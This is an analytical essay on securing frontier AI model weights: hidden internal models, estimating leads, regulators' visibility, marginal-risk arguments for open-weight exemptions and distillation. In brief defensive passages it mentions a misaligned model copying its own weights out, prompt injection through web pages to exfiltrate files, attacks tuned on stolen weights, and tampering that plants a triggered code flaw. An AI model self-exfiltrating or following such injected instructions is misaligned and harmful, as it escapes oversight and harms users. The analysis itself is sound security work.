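The best-documented recent case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026. Outsiders learned that the model existed from a data leak in March. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but offered it only to partners that maintain important software. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, its first model of the same class for the general public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). So 15 weeks passed between the first internal use and the first time any customer could try a model of that class.

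Testing a released model may not reveal all of its abilities. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking, and as Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A rival that tests Fable 5 as a customer can't measure how capable the underlying model is in those fields, but someone who stole the weights could.

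OpenAI has also had undisclosed models. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental research model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard its public models had not reached. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) lists GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 among the models that their developers appear to have used internally before release. Sometimes outsiders know that a model exists but not how good it is. Epoch AI, for example, lists Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased and gives it no score.

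Estimates of the delay depend heavily on the starting date used. The two older figures below come from Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the research group Redwood Research. The GPT-5 figure comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published dates compiled partly with AI.

| Model | Hidden period | Length |
|---|---|---|
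| GPT-4 (2023) | End of main training to release | About 7 months |
| o1 (2024) | Earliest known version to release | 10 months |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR's first access to release | 4 weeks |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | First internal use to announcement | 6 weeks |

The last two delays are shorter partly because they are measured from a later starting point. OpenAI must have had a working version of GPT-5 before it gave one to METR. For security, the delay should be measured from when the weights are first worth stealing, but companies rarely publish that date.

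Buck thinks the delays before release really have become shorter, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Buck guesses that knowing everything an employee of a leading company knows would be about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers safety methods and company politics as well as model capabilities, so it isn't an estimate of how far ahead secret models are.

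The delays may grow again. Buck expects a company confident of a solid lead to feel less pressure to release its models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* adds that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One interviewee thought a company might never release its largest model and instead sell cheaper ones distilled from it, in which case its public models would always be weaker than its best.

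Past delays are therefore least reliable as a guide when one company is far ahead, which is when a rule about leads matters most. The record of these delays also leaves out any model that its developer never released or mentioned.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's unreleased model scores 165 on the ECI, Epoch's general index, and the best public model from a rival scores 160. The frontier gains about 1.25 points a month. If rivals hold models back for *d* months, their best hidden model should score about

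160 + 1.25*d*

| Rivals' delay | Their hidden best | The company's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 162.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 months | 165 | 0 |
| 6 months | 167.5 | −2.5 |

The company is 5 points ahead of every disclosed model. But if it knows only that rivals disclose their models after a delay of two to six months, it can't tell whether it is ahead of or behind their undisclosed models.

This case favours the company because it assumes that the rival released its model today. If the rival released it two months ago, it has had two more months to improve its hidden models. The best of these then scores between 165 and 170, and the company's model at best matches it.

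A rival's rate of progress may also change without outsiders knowing. Anthropic found that its own models improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where it divided the two periods. If a rival's undisclosed rate of progress only doubled, to 2.5 points a month, the range in the original example would become 165 to 175.

Having several rivals makes a lead even less likely, because the company has to be ahead of all of them. Suppose there are three rivals, and each independently has a 30% chance of holding a better secret model. The company then has a 70% chance of being ahead of any given rival, but only a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of being ahead of all three.

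Anthropic's score of 165 for Mythos Preview is uncertain, partly because Anthropic had few tests hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic also scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes many internal tests. Only a small number of shared tests and models connect those scores to other companies' results, so Anthropic warns against comparing them directly with Epoch's public ones. A company can therefore struggle to place its model on the same scale as a rival's, even when it knows its own model very well.

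### Chips and rumours

Outsiders can try to estimate a secret model's capability from the computing power behind it. This works best for ruling companies out, since one with too few chips can't train a very large model. It is much less useful for comparing close rivals. Epoch AI identified the chips used to train 64 of 88 frontier models, and could only narrow down the possibilities for the other 24. Its data includes no estimate of training compute for several leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, even though the public can use them.

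Even a good estimate of a model's training compute would be a poor guide to its capability, as with GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. By Epoch's speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took over seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest that companies report internal models' scores on tests of AI research skills after each major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They also want companies to disclose what share of the computing power used to run models goes to internal ones. They accept that some of these details could reveal a new training run long before release, and that a visible shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They therefore suggest giving the sensitive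 details only to regulators, or to third parties that sign confidentiality agreements.

Until then, companies also rely on rumours about their competitors, which Buck writes some are good at tracking. But DeepSeek's V3 was much better than most people expected, including most employees of American AI companies. Rumours may be a reason to investigate a rival's progress, but they are not clear evidence that no rival is close.

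### What governments can see

The US government's CAISI is probably in the best position to compare unreleased American models, because it has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. It has run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and companies provide versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Those versions are closer to what a thief could make from stolen weights. But the agreements don't cover Meta or the Chinese developers, and their terms can change. CAISI has already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

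Outside testers also tend to get models late. According to miclchen's list, the UK's AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, while METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers who get a rival's model a week before release shorten the time it is hidden from them by only a week. To compare models at the real frontier, they would need access from the first internal use.

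California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these summaries are confidential, need not include the underlying test data, and come with no mechanism for independent verification. They find the same limits in New York's RAISE Act. The summaries are also too infrequent to track a close race, since Mythos Preview's six weeks of secret use could fit between two of them.

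The EU may get even less information. Its Code requires a developer to submit a detailed report when it puts a model on the market, including how it has used that model to build others. For a model that stays internal, the main document is the developer's general safety framework, according to Kwon and Casper. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use.

Anthropic has promised to act faster than these laws require in some cases. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it will publish an analysis within 30 days. Rivals would then learn that Anthropic has a new model, but the analysis wouldn't necessarily include a score they could compare with their own.

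### A confidential comparison

An independent organisation could test every company's best internal model and keep the details private. METR has already obtained much of the access this would need. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used AI and how fast they were progressing. METR used this access to assess the danger from misaligned AI agents inside the companies, but an evaluator could also use it to run the same tests on all four companies' models and rank them.

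The companies in the exercise could redact specific claims and leave at any point without a public note, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary. A company could therefore join a similar comparison, learn that it was about to be declared the leader, and withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. The summary adds that all four companies confirmed they had shared their best models, but an evaluator would find that hard to check.

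| Who | What they can see | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Released models, leaks and rumours | Competition law, if they exchange private plans |
| CAISI | Some unreleased models from five American companies | Trade secrecy and national security |
| California | Summaries of risk from internal use | The summaries are confidential |
| EU AI Office | Detailed reports on models placed on the market | Duties to protect trade secrets |
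| METR | Four companies' best internal models in early 2026 | The companies' consent |

Companies that share unreleased scores and release dates with rivals to estimate their leads could break competition law. US and EU law can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive plans as collusion, because companies that know what their rivals are about to do may compete less hard. An evaluator that tells each company only whether it leads would probably lower this risk, though companies can also collude through an intermediary.

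Even yes-or-no answers about its lead could help a company estimate the score of the best hidden rival. If the company knows that this score lies within a 16-point range, it can halve the range each time it asks whether its lead exceeds a threshold it has chosen, so four answers narrow the range to a single point. The evaluator would have to limit how often companies could ask and let regulators choose the threshold.

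Staff can also leak information without meaning to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies could pass know-how from one to another. They think confidentiality agreements and access controls could manage most of the risk. Secure enclaves, which let people run computations on data they can't see, might help too, but still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

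### Two ways to decide without knowing

Until such a comparison exists, a rule has to specify what happens when nobody knows who leads. It can treat a company as leading until someone disproves it, or as not leading until someone proves that it is, as Anthropic's clause does. The choice matters because proving a lead requires evidence about every rival, while a single better model from one rival disproves it.

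For example, suppose strong security costs a company $200 million, including the cost of delay. The security prevents an expected $1 billion of harm from theft if the company really leads, and none if it doesn't.

| Default | The company leads | The company doesn't lead |
|---|---|---|
| Presume a lead | Pays $200 million | Pays $200 million needlessly |
| Presume no lead | $1 billion of expected harm | No cost |

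Presuming a lead always costs $200 million. If *p* is the probability that the company leads, presuming no lead costs *p* × $1 billion on average, which exceeds $200 million when *p* is above 20%. In the earlier ECI example, *p* is 50% if every delay from two to six months is equally likely. Presuming no lead would then cost $500 million on average, two and a half times as much as presuming a lead.

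The example understates the benefit of the stricter default, because security is still worth something when the only better models are closed. It also understates the cost, because several companies might be unable to disprove a lead at the same time. If only one of them can be ahead, and securing the others prevents nothing, five companies would spend the full $1 billion between them.

The defaults also give companies different reasons to hide or reveal their work. If a rule presumes no lead, the leader has no reason to join a comparison that might prove one, and its rivals' secrecy helps it avoid extra duties. A rival that wanted to slow the leader down could show evaluators an old model and withhold its best one, making the leader look further ahead than it was.

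If a rule presumes that a company has a lead, the company has a reason to seek a comparison with its rivals' models, because the result could free it from the security duty. Its rivals can keep it under that duty by saying nothing about their models. The company might cheat by submitting an early version of its own model or by choosing tests that it expects a rival to win. An evaluator would therefore need to choose the tests and have some way to confirm that it had each company's best model.

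Neither default helps if the regulator doesn't know that a model exists. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview without offering it to the public. A competitor with an equally good model could have said nothing, looked less capable, and faced lighter duties under a rule based on known leads. A regulator could make secrecy less rewarding by treating any large developer that doesn't report its best internal model as the leader. But Kwon and Casper argue that regulators can't reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, so a developer might still lower its duties with a false report.

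Rewarding secrecy would have harms beyond the theft of weights. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that when companies' internal models are far ahead of their public ones, society is more likely to fall behind in understanding the technology, and fewer people can use the best models for work such as safety research. A default that counts a release against a company could widen the gap between internal and public models.

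### Security has to come before the comparison

Even a reliable comparison would come too late for much of the security work. As under the EU's exemption, a model may pull ahead partway through training, before anyone can test the finished version. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published its results, so the model's weights needed protection by then at the latest.

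Suppose a company needs a year to reach SL4, then four months to train a model and one month to test it. To have SL4 in place when training begins, it must start work on security 17 months before it can compare the finished model with any other. Accepting weaker security for the first half of training would let it delay that start by only two months.

The company therefore has to base the decision on a forecast. If its rivals improve by 1 to 1.5 points a month, they will gain 17 to 25.5 points over those 17 months. That 8.5-point range is wider than the 5-point public lead in the earlier example, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the rivals' hidden models or the company's own progress.

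A company does get some warning during training of how capable a model will be. Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and for the first time it arranged a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. A company can add a review like that at short notice, but it can't build an isolated network or replace its hardware in a few weeks.

A company has a strong reason to presume that it has a lead. If it waits for proof before building the security, it has to either stop work or leave the weights exposed while it builds. If it builds the security first and then finds that it isn't ahead, it can relax some of the restrictions, which mainly lets its researchers regain the speed they lost. It won't save much money, because it will have already paid for most of the security.

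## Whether an equally capable open model makes theft harmless

Suppose a company knows for certain that its closed model is no more capable than one that anyone can download. There is a simple argument that it needn't guard the weights very well:

1. The harm of a theft is what the thief can do with the weights beyond what was already possible.
2. An equally capable open-weight model already makes the same things possible.
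3. Strong security costs money and slows research.
4. So security above a basic level isn't worth its cost.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned similarly when it exempted weaker closed models from the Diffusion Rule. Banerjee uses the same kind of reasoning in *Why Steal Model Weights?* to doubt that a thief could sell stolen weights to other governments for much money if open models are only a couple of months behind.

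Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, goes further and expects protection to matter less as models improve. Muffett compares weights with the Unix operating system's source code, which its owners tried to restrict for about 20 years. Universities copied it anyway, and then Linux, a free replacement, made the secrecy worthless. The comparison works well for commercial value but less well for dangerous abilities, because nobody could use a copy of Unix to design a weapon.

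### The expected harm of a theft

The first two steps of the argument amount to a formula:

expected added harm = chance of theft × (harm with the stolen model − harm with the best alternative)

The best alternative is whatever the same people would use if the theft failed. Suppose a stolen model would lead to $10 billion of harm. The chance of theft is 20% with basic security and 2% with strong security, which costs an extra $500 million.

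| Best open model | Harm with it | Extra harm from a theft | Expected harm that strong security prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | $2 billion | $8 billion | $1.44 billion |
| Nearly equal | $9 billion | $1 billion | $180 million |
| Exactly equal | $10 billion | None | None |

Strong security is worth its cost only when the open model is much weaker. A good open model probably also lowers the chance of theft, since thieves have less to gain, which further weakens the case for strong security.

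But the result for the nearly equal model is fragile, because it depends on a small difference between two large guesses. If the stolen model could do $13 billion of harm, 30% more than the estimate, the extra harm would be $4 billion. Strong security would prevent $720 million of that on average, which would make it worth buying.

The size of the harm matters too, even if the percentage gap stays the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. If both models in the middle row were ten times as dangerous, the theft would add $10 billion of harm and strong security would prevent $1.8 billion. As models become more dangerous, the gap between a closed model and the best open one has to be smaller before the closed model's developer can safely ignore it.

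The chance of theft is also hard to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The report distinguishes theft from leaks, which RAND had counted. The lack of confirmed cases may be due more to thieves hiding well than to thefts rarely succeeding.

Most of the burden of security is delay. Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to a project, and if a company divides up its information, fewer people look at each research problem. A measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for a company whose rivals are a few months behind. But almost no use of a model, even by the company's own researchers, requires direct access to its weights, so guarding the weights should be much less burdensome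 than guarding everything the company knows.

Brundage also treats whether particular weights deserve protection as a separate question from whether anyone should develop the means to protect them. Some weights will always be worth guarding well, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train. So even if the argument succeeds for today's model, it only justifies leaving the strongest protections switched off, and a company may still need to have them ready.

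### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

The formula measures marginal risk, an idea that researchers first applied to AI models in a debate about open release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, traces it to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others. The brief urged people to judge open models by how much risk they add beyond what closed models or older technology already pose.

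Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and gives evidence of what open models add to that risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

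They used the method to check seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own preliminary analysis, open models added little risk by finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for that and defenders could use the new models too. But open models added considerable risk by making it easy to create fake sexual images of real people. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024, when no downloadable model could build working attacks on a web browser.

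NTIA adopted the idea in its July 2024 report on open weights. Its *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than that from other technology, and additional to the risk from weights already widely available. The last condition is the closest to an open-weight exemption, and NTIA based it on the difficulty of withdrawing weights after release. NTIA recommended in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government not restrict open weights for the time being.

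Companies then began to apply the idea to their own models. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's test was especially demanding, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Microsoft for making its assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

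There is still no agreed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between a standard fixed at some past date and a comparison that accounts for the risk a model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with mature safety-critical industries, which mostly use a stable standard to judge the risk that remains after precautions. Tse and colleagues decide how much testing an open release needs by its distance from closed models. A release that exceeds the closed frontier would get outside audits and continuous monitoring, and one well below it would get lighter measures. They add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

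Using marginal risk to set security reverses the original comparison. The 2024 debate was about how much risk an open model adds when closed models already exist, whereas an open-weight exemption depends on how much a stolen closed model adds when open ones do. Each use makes sense separately, but together they can become circular if one developer publishes its weights because closed models are just as capable, and another then relaxes its security because those weights are public. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe an example of the first step: OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss, which it judged not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed.

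### Equal scores, unequal models

An open model can match a closed one on average and still be much worse at something dangerous, such as hacking, where Barry found the best open model six to seven months behind. Companies also build specialised versions of their models. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes one that OpenAI trained to find exploitable flaws and offers to trusted defenders. Its weights could be well worth stealing even if an open model matched OpenAI's general-purpose models.

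Comparing models skill by skill solves most of this problem, but it misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method. Two models with the same score in a skill may also succeed at different tasks. Suppose an open model and a closed model each solve half the tasks in a hacking test, and success with one is independent of success with the other. An attacker who stole the closed model could use both to solve 75% of the tasks, up from 50% with the open model alone. Testers can check for this by counting the tasks that only the closed model solves.

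A stolen version's lack of safeguards probably isn't a more serious difference, because anyone can train away an open model's refusals too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that users have already done this to thousands of open text models. A thief who takes an unrestricted version skips a step that others have often already done for the open model.

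It is much harder to give a model knowledge that it never learned. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it covers a whole field of science. Filtering has also failed, including in one attempt with gpt-oss, and it may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

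If filtering works, an open model could match a closed one in mathematics, programming and general biology but know little about dangerous viruses. The more carefully open developers filter, the more reason closed developers have to guard unfiltered models. Evaluators can account for this by retraining the open model on the missing material, as a determined attacker would, before comparing the two. If retraining restores the skill cheaply, stealing the closed model adds little risk; otherwise, the two models were not equally capable.

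Running costs can matter even when both models can do the same job. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* gives a rough guess that a model the size of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would need about 100 high-end chips, costing around $10,000 a day. Far fewer people could afford that than could download the file. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends comparing the total cost of reaching a given quality, including the cost of checking results, because a cheap model that produces many false leads can cost more overall.

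For example, suppose it costs $100 to check each attempted attack.

| | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, with checking | Successes for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | $200 | 10% | $3,000 | 333 |
| Stolen model | $600 | 50% | $1,400 | 714 |

The stolen model more than doubles what a fixed budget buys, but the thief also has to pay for the theft. RAND's OC3 operations cost up to $1 million. If each successful attack saves $1,600, a theft at that price would pay for itself only after 625 successful attacks, which rules out most small criminals but not a government.

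High running costs might also make stealing any model less attractive. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training budgets stop growing but models use 100 times as much computation to answer requests. Stealing the weights would then save only the training cost, and a thief who used the model widely would spend far more on running it. The same expense would make open models less useful to attackers, so it isn't clear whether the difference in usefulness between stolen and open models would grow or shrink.

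Williams and colleagues, writing about model safeguards in general, list two further conditions for a rival's model to be a real substitute: bad actors must know what it can do and be able to switch to it easily. A group that can steal weights from a leading company can presumably find and run an open model. The conditions matter more if the thief publishes the weights, since news of the leak could reach people who had never heard of the open model.

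Finally, the weights may reveal trade secrets. Banerjee thinks they reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the company trained the model on internal documents or lets it keep learning while in use. In those cases, a thief might learn the company's methods by asking the stolen model. Those methods could be valuable even if the open model were just as capable and cheap to run, because its developer may have used different ones, and the thief could train a new model with whichever are better. The company can avoid much of the danger by keeping internal documents out of the training data. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has already taken many of the secrets, which is a reason to protect the company's whole network and not just the weights.

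### Harms that an open model doesn't replace

The harms discussed so far come from using the stolen model as a tool. An intruder can also do harm that depends little on the model's capability.

An intruder who can alter a model's weights could, for example, make a programming model insert a hidden flaw into customers' software whenever a certain phrase appears. An equally capable open model doesn't help the intruder do this, because the customers aren't using it. But protection against tampering doesn't require secrecy. A company can regularly compare a digital fingerprint of its weights with a trusted record, as developers of open models also need to do. This is a good reply to the argument for strong secrecy, but it doesn't justify the EU's exemption, which also lifts the duty to prevent sabotage.

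A stolen copy can also help someone attack the live service. An attacker who has the weights can test millions of inputs without the company noticing, find the ones that defeat the model's training, and use only those on the service. Attacks developed on a different model sometimes work too, but those developed on a copy of the target are much more likely to.

An attacker who only wants the live model's help with a crime could use an equally capable open model instead. The danger of theft is to the company's customers. Many models now read email and web pages for users, and an attacker can hide instructions in a page to make the model send private files elsewhere. CAISI tests models for this kind of hijacking. The company can add filters outside the model, which a thief with only the weights can't study, but keeping the weights secret would still be safer. An old model with millions of users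 could therefore be worth protecting long after open models overtake it.

Weights can also contain private data. A hospital might train a model on patients' records, and a thief could extract some of them by querying a stolen copy without limit. An open model that is equally good at medicine doesn't contain those records, so there is a strong reason to guard the hospital's model. The reason is the data, so it would apply equally to a model far below the open frontier. Brundage counts models trained on very sensitive data among those that will always deserve protection.

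Commercial loss is a weaker objection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft can threaten a developer's business and erase what may be years of a country's technological advantage. But if an equally capable model is free, the country has no such advantage to lose, and customers who care only about capability and price can already switch to it. Banerjee also doubts that a foreign government could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it would lack the chips and scale to compete with the original developer. In any case, the developer bears most of the commercial loss itself, so it has a reason to prevent theft even without a rule requiring it.

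Finally, the model might copy its own weights out. Banerjee includes a misaligned model among the possible attackers. An equally capable open model wouldn't make this harmless, because the danger depends on what the escaped model would do outside its developer's control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and adding a second such model could double that probability.

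If two models were exactly equal in every skill, after retraining and at the same running cost, the objections about hidden skills, safeguards, filtered data and cost would disappear. These would remain:

| Remaining harm | What its size depends on | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | What the weights reveal about the company's methods | Keeping internal documents out of training |
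| Tampering | How much customers rely on the model | Checking the weights for changes |
| Attacks on the live service | How many people use the model, and what it can reach | Keeping the weights secret, with filters outside the model |
| Private data | How sensitive the training data is | Keeping the data out, or guarding the weights |
| A model copying itself | How likely the model is to act against its developer | Monitoring the model and limiting outgoing data |

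None of these depends on how far the model is ahead of open models. Most have cheaper remedies than defending against a foreign intelligence service, so they support basic security for every widely used model more clearly than they support SL4.

### When both models are too dangerous

Even if a theft would add no danger, the total danger might still be unacceptable. The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a hypothetical laboratory that works on dangerous viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless wouldn't make this acceptable. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

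Small increases in marginal risk can also add up. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk could be 2.6 times as large after ten models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* links this problem to comparing new models with the riskiest ones already available, rather than with the technology of, say, 2023.

There is a good reply to this objection when the other model's weights are already public. A second careless laboratory adds a separate chance of a pandemic, nearly doubling the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%. But once a virus has spread around the world, locking up another sample of it protects hardly anyone. Published weights are similar, because attackers can already get a model that capable, and guarding another one like it doesn't change that.

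A comment on the post calculates how much risk each additional developer adds. It assumes that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and that the first AI to reach that level has a 90% chance of being misaligned enough to do it. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepts that several developers' risks can overlap, but objects that the calculation ignores the possibility of all of them agreeing to stop. That objection is fair while developers still control their models, but no agreement can recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

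Someone can therefore believe that both models are far too dangerous and still think it a waste to spend $500 million guarding the second one against misuse. The money might do more good if spent on fixing software or screening synthetic DNA orders, since those defences work against people using either model. The baseline may well be dangerous already. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes October's wave of critical software flaws as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise.

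The reply fails when the other model is closed. Both developers can still protect their weights, and if each cites the other's weak security, neither has to improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of companies behaving recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do the same. Meta's 2025 test has an extreme form of this flaw. If either of two equal models would be enough for a catastrophe, neither is necessary for it, so neither reaches the critical threshold.

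Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. NTIA adopted marginal risk but also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

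The reply also gives a great deal of power to whoever publishes first. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even though another would consider it too dangerous to release. Under an open-weight exemption, that decision would also end the duty to guard every less capable closed model. A government that thinks the total risk is too high therefore has to act before the open release, because requiring stronger security for closed models afterwards won't undo it.

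## How the open-weight baseline moves

Open-weight models keep improving, so a closed model that is worth stealing today may be worth little to a thief in a year. Security therefore usually only delays thieves' access to a capability until they can download an equally capable open-weight model.

### How much time security buys

The time a thief gains is

thief's advantage = date when an open model catches up − date of the theft

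or nothing, if the open model comes first. Suppose a company finishes a model three months before releasing it as a service, and open models match it four months after the release. Someone who steals the weights on the day the model is finished gets seven months with abilities that nobody can download. Someone who steals them five months after the release gains nothing, because an equally capable open model came out a month earlier.

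Open models have been slower to catch up in hacking, so the last column assumes that they need seven months after the release.

| Time of theft | Advantage if open models need four months | Advantage if they need seven months |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is finished | 7 months | 10 months |
| At release | 4 months | 7 months |
| Two months after release | 2 months | 5 months |
| Five months after release | None | 2 months |

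These delays are close to the lags that Epoch AI measured in 2026, though the next open model may take more or less time. If a rule lifted protection as soon as open models matched this model overall, its hacking ability would be worth stealing for another three months.

Protection is worth most before release. Suppose a thief is equally likely to succeed in any month until open models catch up. In the four-month case, the period before release is only three of the seven months but accounts for two thirds of the expected advantage. A theft in that period gives the thief an average lead of 5.5 months over open models, compared with two months for a later theft. In the seven-month case, the period before release still accounts for about half. The true share is probably higher, because after release a criminal can get some of the same help by opening an account.

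Security can be useful even if it eventually fails. If it holds off a thief from when the model is finished until its release, it removes three of the seven months. RAND expects a standard operation by a leading state hacking group to take about a year, so a group that started from nothing when the model was finished would finish too late. But a group that had already been inside the company's network for years might need only days.

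The time before open models catch up helps only if defenders use it. If they get early access to a model that finds software flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, they can find and fix the flaws before attackers do. Suppose such a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common programs, and defenders fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. If open models catch up after seven months, about 210 flaws remain, whereas someone who stole the weights on the first day would have had all 1,000 available to exploit.

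Lambert, writing in Interconnects, welcomes a delay of 6–18 months before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities, but wants independent measurements of how much defenders achieve in that time. Some flaws, such as those in old equipment that nobody updates, may never get fixed, and some defences, such as new vaccines, can take years. In these cases, a delay of a few months does less to reduce harm and may only postpone it.

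### Closed models help open ones catch up

When open models catch up depends partly on closed developers, because rivals learn from their products what is possible and can use those products as research tools. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba used Anthropic's Claude models to help build its infrastructure for developing models, including the environments where its models practise tasks.

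A more direct route is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger one's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early academic example, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then further trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on these examples.

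US and Chinese AI labs influence each other. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

This creates a loop in any open-weight exemption, because a closed model's answers can help train the open model whose release later removes the requirement to secure the closed model's weights.

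### The accusations and the replies

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens of text since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and believe it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

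The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July, only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for part of that time because the US government briefly put export controls on it. If the agencies are right, Moonshot probably used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of Kimi K3's training, since there was little time for anything else.

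The agencies are less convincing about DeepSeek. They say it distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

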